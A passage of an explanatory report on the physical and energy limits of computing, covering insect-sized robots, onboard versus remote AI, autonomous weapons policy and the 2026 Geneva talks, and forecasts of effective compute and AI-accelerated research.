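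Even then, flights would be short. If a one-gram lithium battery held 700 joules, it could power the present wings and electronics for about five and a half minutes, but a heavier robot would need more power to stay up. If the electronics used no power, the flight would last only about 20 seconds longer. Insects store energy in fat, which holds about 50 times as much per gram as the battery. Some earlier flying robots used solar cells lit by a laser or very bright lamp instead of batteries, but they could fly only briefly and only where the light reached them.

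The robot's three sensors together weigh about 17 times as much as its processor and use 75 milliwatts, compared with the processor's 44.5. To avoid obstacles without a pilot, the robot would need more distance sensors and a small camera, which would add weight.

Computing becomes a serious constraint only if the robot needs a demanding planner. Hsiao and colleagues think that the robot would need to update its route only once or twice per second, and that a simple planner could run on the present processor. The neural-network planner that Ramkumar and colleagues tested used 0.39 joules per plan on the T4. At one or two plans per second, it would need three to six times the power of all the robot's electronics. They propose a specialised chip that would use a fortieth as much, or about 10 to 20 milliwatts, but nobody has built it.

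The swimming robots are limited mainly by how much light their solar cells can turn into electricity. Bigger cells would leave even less room for memory, and a bigger memory would leak more power. Brighter light could help in a laboratory dish, but much less light would reach a robot deep inside living tissue.

Computing efficiency matters much more at this size. The smallest flying wasps are also about 0.2 millimetres long and have fewer than 10,000 neurons. If the computation needed to simulate a brain grows in proportion to its number of neurons, the lower estimate for the fruit fly implies about 7 × 10⁷ FLOP/s for the wasp. Doing that on 75 nanowatts would require about three times the estimated CMOS limit on energy efficiency, even if the robot used no power for swimming, sensing or memory.

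## What small cheap computers change in autonomous machines

When MIT's 1.3-gram flying robot landed on a sunflower, a person chose its route and a desktop computer did the calculations. Many much larger robots also rely on a pilot or a distant computer. A robot with enough computing power on board needs neither. As chips become cheaper and more efficient, smaller robots can carry enough computing power to work this way.

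### What a robot gains from its own computer

A robot with its own computer can react sooner than one that relies on a data centre. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the fast program that controls a robot's movements has tens of milliseconds for each step. A round trip to a data centre takes about 100 milliseconds on average, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels a metre.

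A robot with its own computer can also work without a radio link. Walls and distance weaken radio signals, opponents can jam them, and anyone with the right receiver can trace them. They take 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could steer NASA's Ingenuity helicopter. A phone processor kept the 1.8-kilogram helicopter on course by tracking the ground with a camera. NASA had planned up to five flights, but Ingenuity made 72 between 2021 and 2024. The last flight damaged the helicopter after it crossed smooth sand with few features for the navigation program to track.

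Onboard computing can also make the number of machines an owner can afford depend mainly on the price of each machine, rather than on operators' wages. Suppose an inspection drone costs $1,000 and lasts for 500 hours of flying, and its pilot earns $30 an hour. Leaving aside repairs and electricity, the drone costs $2 an hour, so the total with a pilot is $32. If the drones fly themselves and one person supervises 100 of them at the same wage, the total falls to $2.30 an hour for each drone.

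### When a distant computer is still better

The most capable programs for controlling robots are too large to run on the computers that many robots can carry. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, often have billions of parameters.

Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, compared running robots' AI models for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects on onboard computers, nearby servers and a cloud data centre. An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small onboard computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, couldn't hold all the models at once. The larger Jetson Thor could, but it drained the robots' batteries up to 160% faster. One of the robots, the TurtleBot 4, has a 26-watt-hour battery. A Thor running at its maximum of 130 watts would empty it in 12 minutes, even if the robot stood still.

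The table compares how long a robot waits for a decision. The first row comes from the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) and the others from *VLA-ULAP* by Cao, Oi and colleagues (2026).

| Task | Computer small enough for a robot | More powerful computer |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, same model on both | 204 milliseconds | 196 milliseconds, including the network |
| Controlling movements, same model on both | 458 milliseconds | 76 milliseconds, plus any network delay |
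| Controlling an arm, small model against a large one | 21 milliseconds, 0.12 joules | 289 milliseconds, 40 joules, plus any network delay |

In the navigation test, the remote server was slightly faster on average, but its delays varied more and sometimes rose sharply. The developers therefore consider the onboard computer more dependable for tasks such as tracking a moving object. The last row compares different models, so the gain it shows comes from using a simpler program rather than from moving the same program on board.

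Whether sending an image over Wi-Fi or processing it onboard uses less of the robot's battery depends on how much computing the image needs. Cao and colleagues cite measurements in which sending one image took hundreds of millijoules. At 0.3 joules, sending the image uses more than twice as much energy as a decision by the small onboard model, not counting the power the onboard computer draws when idle. With a large model, sending the image uses less energy. Running the Thor for 458 milliseconds at full power would take 60 joules, about 200 times as much.

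More efficient chips would shift this balance, but only if memory improves too. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, or about 4 × 10¹² for an image and instruction totaling 300 tokens. This arithmetic would use 3 joules at the H100's 16-bit efficiency, ten times as much as the radio, and 0.015 joules at the estimated CMOS limit. But reading all the parameters from main memory even once would take 0.56 joules at today's 5 picojoules per bit. Storing them at 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce this to 0.14 joules, less than the energy needed to send the image.

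Very small robots have more reason to avoid sending images by radio. Sending ten images per second at 0.3 joules each would take 3 watts, more than the MIT robot uses to fly. MIT's Gleanmer chip could add each image to a map using about 4 millijoules, even with its supporting circuits always on. A tiny robot would probably send smaller images over a weaker radio, which would reduce the difference in energy.

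Distant computers have another advantage in factories, where many robots can share one server. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that powerful servers connected by fast Wi-Fi responded up to about three times as fast as a Thor on the robot. But many robots sending video at once can saturate the network. Pohland and colleagues found that compressing the images could reduce accuracy by nearly 20%, and a few tens of milliseconds of extra delay could reduce accuracy in handling objects by more than 10%. The energy savings are also uncertain. *ORICF* (2026) estimates that moving a language model off a robot cut energy use by 65.8%, but it calculated this from processor load instead of measuring the power.

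A robot can also combine a small local model with a large remote one. Cao and colleagues used a large model, with about 400 times as many parameters as the small one, for occasional decisions and the small model for the rest. In trials with a real robot arm, this reduced calls to the large model by about 70% without lowering the success rate. In two simulated tasks with changing scenes, the faster responses raised the success rate by 11 and 15.5 percentage points over the large model alone. The small model had learned each task from demonstrations or recordings of the large model's successes, so it couldn't do a completely new task by itself.

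### Civilian uses

Most demonstrated civilian uses involve machines weighing a kilogram or more. Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that by 2015 robots could explore a building and map its interior. The same ability lets a drone inspect a mine or an industrial tank where radio signals don't reach.

Search and rescue robots have reached realistic trials. In 2021 the American military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which teams of walking, driving and flying robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and dummies standing in for survivors. The robots often had no working radio link, and each team had only one human supervisor. The winning team found 23 of the 40 objects. Insect-sized robots could fit through much narrower gaps in rubble, and engineers at Berkeley had this use in mind when they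 began work on one in 1998. Using such small robots for rescue remains a proposal, since the MIT robot still gets its power through a wire.

Robotic pollination is also only a proposal at insect size. Besides landing on flowers, the robot would have to find open ones, move pollen between them and fly long enough to be useful. The sunflower flight lasted 30 seconds. If the robot could carry a one-gram battery, it would have enough energy for about ten such flights.

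In medicine, the swimming robots the size of a grain of salt could monitor the health of individual cells, according to their developers. So far the robots have worked only in laboratory liquids, and inside the body they would need a power source other than light.

### Surveillance

Intelligence agencies wanted insect-sized machines long before computers could control them. In the 1970s the CIA built a flying device the size of a dragonfly, but abandoned it because it was too hard to control in a crosswind. DARPA later tried to put electronics into living insects, which provide their own muscles and fuel. In 2008 researchers demonstrated a beetle that took off, turned and landed in response to electrical signals.

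A camera that runs its own recognition software no longer has to send video to a human viewer. One uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 900 kilobytes, while a message giving a person's identity, a place and a time could fit into 100 bytes. Sending the message takes far less energy and is harder to detect. An agency can then use more cameras than it could pay people to watch, which makes surveillance of a whole population cheaper.

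Efficient chips would help a robot that sits still much more than one that flies. A one-gram battery could run the MIT robot's present electronics for more than an hour and a half on the ground, but could keep the robot flying for only a few minutes. Halving the power the electronics use would double the time on the ground but hardly lengthen the flight.

### Russell's argument about scale

Autonomous weapons, as the term is used at the United Nations, can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, argues that their main danger is scale. A million rifles can do great harm only if a million soldiers carry them, which takes the support of a whole country, but a few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons. Groups much smaller than a state could therefore acquire weapons of mass destruction if they had enough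 money.

In a discussion recorded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, Russell and the researcher Zachary Kallenborn named industrial production and miniaturisation as two conditions for this. *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (Russell, 2022) connects miniaturisation directly to chips. At the time, the computer and battery needed for full autonomy fitted only on quadcopters about 50 centimetres wide. Russell expected that specialised low-power chips could shrink the weapons to a few centimetres, so that a million would fit in one shipping container.

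The computing part of this forecast looks sound, since Gleanmer is a specialised low-power chip of this kind. But efficient chips don't reduce the energy needed to fly.

Russell argues that a handful of improvised autonomous weapons would pose much the same threat as a handful of remotely piloted ones, although attacks without a radio link would be harder to trace. Autonomy matters more in large attacks, because a small group can't train thousands of pilots. Central control can also replace pilots, without any onboard AI, and companies already fly displays of more than 3,000 drones this way. But central control depends on radio links that an opponent can attack.

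Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons could protect civilians. American and British diplomats have said that identifying targets automatically would make attacks more accurate. Russell replies that the argument holds only if armies use the new weapons in the same situations as the old ones. If the weapons are cheap and need no pilots, more groups may use them, more often and for worse purposes, and total deaths could rise even if each strike is more accurate.

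Fast reactions can also be dangerous. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the defence analyst Paul Scharre compares a war between autonomous systems to automated trading, where programs have caused sudden market crashes before people could step in. He worries about a similar "flash war", in which each side gives its machines more freedom in order to keep up with the other's.

### Onboard AI in military drones in 2025 and 2026

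The best-documented use of onboard AI in current drones is narrower than the full autonomy Russell describes. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. A pilot still has to choose each target, but the kit lets the drone keep following it after jamming cuts the radio link.

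Optical fibre is a simpler alternative to onboard AI for dealing with jamming. Both sides in Ukraine steer some drones through a thin fibre that unwinds behind them, which keeps the pilot in control but limits how far the drone can go.

Evidence that weapons have chosen human targets by themselves is less clear. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that drones such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya. The word "remotely" leaves it uncertain whether the drones acted by themselves. By November 2026, diplomats were discussing such weapons amid growing alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, as Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*.

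Smaller weapons are also becoming more accurate. NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, described a move from a few expensive weapons to many small, cheap and precise ones. According to *Beast in the Machine* (2026), precision may soon be nearly universal. Both sources cover guided weapons in general, many of which need a human operator or follow a preset route.

### Kurzweil's forecast and the limits on small machines

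In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare in 2009, many no larger than small birds. By 2019, he expected most flying weapons to be tiny, some as small as insects, and researchers to be working on microscopic ones. Ross Dawson's *Ray Kurzweil* lists the 2009 forecasts among his successes. Kling's *small machine warfare* says that drones are only now becoming important, which is hard to reconcile with Dawson's list, and that flying weapons had not shrunk to the size of insects by 2019.

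The miss was typical of Kurzweil's forecasts for that year. Volunteers graded 105 of them, and half of the ratings were "false". Computing did improve greatly, though. At the pace of Koomey's law since 2000, computers did about 170 times as much work per joule in 2019 as in 1999. If computing had been the main obstacle, flying weapons should have shrunk much more than they did.

Energy for flight was the main obstacle, and in 2026 it still is. Even with a one-gram battery, which it can't yet lift, the MIT robot could fly only about 330 metres at one metre per second. Larger drones fly much further, but they are easier to see and cost more.

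Wind is another limit that better chips can only partly overcome. A good computer can correct for gusts, as insects do, but a machine can't move forward against a wind that exceeds its own top speed. Rain and cold are also problems, because a raindrop can weigh more than an insect-sized robot and batteries deliver less energy at low temperatures.

Kling points out that small machines can't travel far or fast, so an attacker has to bring them close first. A larger vehicle could carry them, but defenders could then look for the vehicle. Nets and closed windows also stop machines too light to break through them. Onboard computing protects a drone from jamming of its control link, but not from physical barriers or attempts to confuse its sensors.

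In an article published by CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, Scharre called *Slaughterbots*, a film that Russell helped to make about swarms of tiny armed drones, "very much science fiction". After the film's defenders replied, Scharre wrote in CNAS (2018) that people who agree on what is technically possible can still disagree about what will happen. He thinks much of the dispute is about how governments and other institutions would react. Kling thinks a state hit by a swarm might respond with massive retaliation. The threat of this could deter another government, but would be less likely to deter an attacker whom nobody can identify.

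### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, its members agreed to start developing rules and to do so within two years.

The countries left open whether the rules would be legally binding. According to Farge, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. During the talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had called on states to act immediately to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The chair, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, called the result a significant achievement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding treaty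 put civilians at risk. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stressed that the countries had made no firm commitment to restrain the weapons.

Reaching a strong agreement by 2028 will be difficult because any one of the 128 members can block the text. Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest moving the negotiations elsewhere. Russell had proposed the UN General Assembly, which doesn't require unanimity. In 1996 it adopted the treaty banning all nuclear tests, after the treaty had stalled in a conference that required unanimity. A treaty adopted this way would still not bind countries that refused to join, and those could include the main producers of the weapons.

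The technology will also change during the talks. If AI chips' performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the same money will buy more than twice as much computing in two years.

### Why small, cheap weapons are hard to verify

Inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone is autonomous, because the same aircraft can run with or without software that waits for a pilot's command, and its owner can switch the software after the inspectors leave. Russell sees no practical way to stop autonomous software from spreading once someone has written it. He therefore proposes controls on the hardware. Drone makers would check who their customers are, restrict where their products can fly and build in a way to disable them. Armies would buy remotely piloted weapons whose onboard computers have no connection to the firing controls, so that a change of software couldn't make them autonomous.

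Stocks of small autonomous weapons are easy to hide. A reactor or an enrichment plant is a large building with unusual equipment, but if Russell's estimate is right, a shipping container in an ordinary port could hold a million weapons. Low cost adds to the problem, because cheap drones use the same kinds of cameras, motors and processors as toys and phones. Governments can look for a large AI training project by tracking the hundreds of thousands of advanced chips it needs, but tracking chips would reveal little about drones, which may need only one ordinary chip each.

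Large stocks are still easier to detect than small ones. Somebody has to order the parts, assemble them and test the result. Russell suggests that intelligence agencies watch for bulk purchases and new assembly lines. An agreement might therefore limit the very large swarms that worry him most, even if it couldn't stop a workshop from making a few dozen drones.

Another option is to ban only the smallest weapons. In 2019 a group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, brought together by the physicist Max Tegmark, considered setting a minimum weight. Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, still roughly observed, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. A minimum weight would prohibit swarms of tiny weapons aimed at people, while allowing the major powers to keep developing autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell considers this better than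 nothing, but warns that it would mean accepting in principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for a lower limit. Inspectors could check a weapon's weight much more easily than its software, but the banned weapons would be the easiest to hide from them.

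## What the remaining room implies for AI forecasts

If hardware can still become hundreds or millions of times as efficient, AI might improve a great deal too. Forecasting that improvement requires a way to combine gains from better chips, more chips and better software. It also requires a reason to expect those gains to come quickly, which physical limits don't provide.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the computation used, multiplied by how many times more efficient the software is than at some earlier date. If new methods can train a model of a given ability with a tenth of the operations it took at that date, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run that uses them counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.

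*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates the growth of effective compute by multiplying three rates. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and training methods become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold increase a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. Some recent estimates put the gain in training efficiency at sixfold a year, which would double the annual growth factor.

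Effective compute measures what goes into AI, not how capable the resulting system is. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed amount of ability or multiplies it.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought estimated in 2025 how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits. It considered three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, and builds more chips with the help of robots. It set aside human constraints such as regulation, and called the work a rough research note.

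The software estimate starts with a human lifetime of learning, which takes about 10²⁴ operations. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Better data than people learn from, and better algorithms than the brain's, might add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

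Chip technology adds about two orders of magnitude if it stops at the CMOS limit, or about six if it approaches the Landauer limit.

Forethought measures chip production by the energy available to run the chips. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add nine more.

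The table adds up these gains in orders of magnitude. The last column also replaces Forethought's guess about GPT-6 with an estimate for the actual model.

| Sources of gain | Forethought | Chips stop at the CMOS limit | CMOS limit and actual GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 14 | 12 |
| All three, on Earth | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| All three, with all the Sun's energy | 32 | 28 | 26 |

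If chip technology stops improving at the CMOS limit, every total that includes it becomes 10,000 times smaller. Most of the 23 orders of magnitude of room that Forethought estimates on Earth would still remain, because more than half of them come from software.

### The weakest inputs

Among the figures for growth on Earth, the one for software is the largest and the least certain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Our World in Data gives Epoch AI's estimate that its training took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about a hundredth of what Forethought assumed. Using that estimate shrinks the gap between the model and a human lifetime of learning from five orders of magnitude to three, and lowers the midpoint for software from 12 to 10.

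The gap may be smaller still. Commenters in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cite a statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the statement, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. That figure would lower the midpoint to 9.

The calculation also assumes that the model's operations are as useful as the brain's, although the model may be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The number of operations the brain performs is uncertain, and published estimates for a fruit fly differ by a factor of a million. The allowance for surpassing the brain is mostly judgement, and its range of six orders of magnitude is as large as the gain Forethought expects from all improvements in chip technology.

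The upper figure for chips holds only if an operation erases just ten bits. Counting the information lost at every gate would lower it by about a factor of ten, and requiring transistors to switch reliably would lower it further.

The figure for production on Earth is physically possible but extreme. The world uses about 5 × 10²⁰ joules of primary energy a year, an average of 16 trillion watts. Using 3,000 times as much would take more than a quarter of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

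### A year of the world's energy

Ho and colleagues use their CMOS limit to estimate the largest training run that energy supplies would allow. They suppose that one run uses as much energy as the whole world did in 2021:

5 × 10²⁰ joules × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

They round this to 10³⁵, which is about 10 billion times as much computation as GPT-4's training took and about 150 million times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the highest in Epoch AI's database. A larger training run may already exist, because about half of the database's notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the estimates error ranges of 3-fold to 31-fold in either direction, depending on the quality of the evidence.

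Most of the factor of 150 million comes from using more energy. If Astra's training had run at the H100's peak efficiency, it would have used about 190 gigawatt-hours, or about 1/740,000 of the world's annual energy use. Better chips would contribute only the remaining factor of about 200. Running the imagined project for a year would take about 7 billion chips, each drawing as much power as Nvidia's Rubin.

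The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run would reach the energy-based ceiling in about 13 years. Chips would take 20 years to reach the CMOS limit at the recent pace of Koomey's law, so training runs would outgrow the world's energy supply in less than 13 years. Shortages of money, chips or power plants would almost certainly slow the trend first.

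### Why room for progress doesn't make it fast

The distance to a limit shows how far progress could go, but not how long it would take. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold in one year. If each tenfold gain after that takes 20% less time than the last, Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of software progress take less than five years. If each takes 25% longer than the last, the same progress takes 54 years. In the accelerating case, raising the limit from 12 to 18 orders of magnitude adds only three months.

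Forecasts of very fast progress therefore depend mainly on whether AI speeds up its own development. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, the growth rate itself can rise. Genewein and colleagues point out that such growth in finite systems normally slows well before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. They consider it unknown when the slowdown would begin for AI research. Forethought also accepts that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reached a physical limit.

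The physical limits are too far from today's hardware to stop progress soon. The next table shows how long it would take to reach them at recent rates of improvement.

| Source of gain | Room, orders of magnitude | Recent pace | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 3-fold to 6-fold a year | 15 to 25 |
| Chips, to the CMOS limit | 2.2 | doubling every 2.7 years | 20 |
| Chips, to Forethought's ceiling | 6.5 | doubling every 2.7 years | 58 |
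| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 2.5-fold a year | 13 |

The production rate comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026), which reports that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The 2.5-fold rate includes gains from better chips, so production alone would take more than 13 years. Even that longer estimate is hard to believe, since the last step would be to cover much of the planet with solar panels.

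Hardware changes more slowly than software. Developers can use a better training method in their next model, but they can't use a better transistor until factories can make it. IBM's nanostack, for example, is roughly five years or more from production. AI could shorten the design work, but companies would still have to build factories and power plants and learn to produce the new chips reliably.

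### Evidence from 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also warns that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

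Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but considered this very uncertain.

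The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. The extrapolation relies heavily on one company's recent results, and the figure for all developers is a reason for caution.

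Google's evidence is mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a Google safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Some of the work was becoming automated, but people remained involved. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, since speeding up some tasks need not speed up the whole process much.

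There is much less evidence that AI is speeding up chip technology. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-generated improvements to circuits in a production chip, but these don't show that whole generations of chips are arriving sooner. At 16 bits, Rubin is only about 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 of 2022. Any recent help from AI may not be visible yet, because engineers design a chip well before it goes on sale.

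### Human and organisational limits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to find out whether institutions can make testing faster without losing its benefits.

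They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents had produced. This is compatible with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks, but it weakens the argument that speeding up many research tasks will lead to fully automated research, because someone still has to choose worthwhile questions and judge unclear results.

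Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to automate the tasks where people remain the bottleneck. They also argue that AI could spread widely even if the best models stopped improving. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1,000 in ten years. Even with cheap AI, a hospital or a power company may still need years to change how it works.

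Human delays affect hardware more directly, because companies need permits, grid connections, trained workers and investors before they can build factories and data centres. Forethought's totals leave out these constraints, so they describe what might be physically possible rather than what people are likely to build.

### Moravec's forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain by starting with the retina. He thought the retina detected about a million edges and movements ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected a machine costing about $1,000 to reach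 this speed in the 2020s.

Whether the hardware forecast came true depends on the precision. Nvidia's RTX 5090 went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though a complete computer costs more.

| Precision | RTX 5090, operations per second | Compared with Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 17 times as fast |
| 32 bits | about 10¹⁴ | about equal |
| 64 bits | 1.6 × 10¹² | 60 times slower |

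The forecast looks remarkably good at 32 bits. But Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, while a graphics card reaches its top speed only on work that splits into many similar operations. He made the same distinction for Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated it at 3 trillion instructions per second for chess but only about a billion for other work.

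His forecast for memory was much too optimistic. He assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected memory to keep growing in step with speed. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less.

Moravec also expected AI to improve at the pace researchers got faster computers. He blamed slow progress between 1960 and 1990 partly on slow hardware, since most AI programs ran on machines that executed about a million instructions per second. Later progress supports the idea that AI needed more computing power, but a machine with the speed he estimated for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, would be too slow to train today's best models. It would take about 300,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra.

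He did foresee that large computers would do the training and smaller ones would run the trained programs. He suggested that the large machines might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of about 3.5 million RTX 5090s.

The order in which machines gained abilities also fits his account. He compared progress to a flood that would cover arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Robots still struggle with many ordinary physical tasks.

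A forecast based on hardware alone would have missed how much software improved on the same machines. The July 2025 Qwen model answered about twice as many difficult science questions correctly as a similarly sized model from a year earlier, and the same gaming card could run both.
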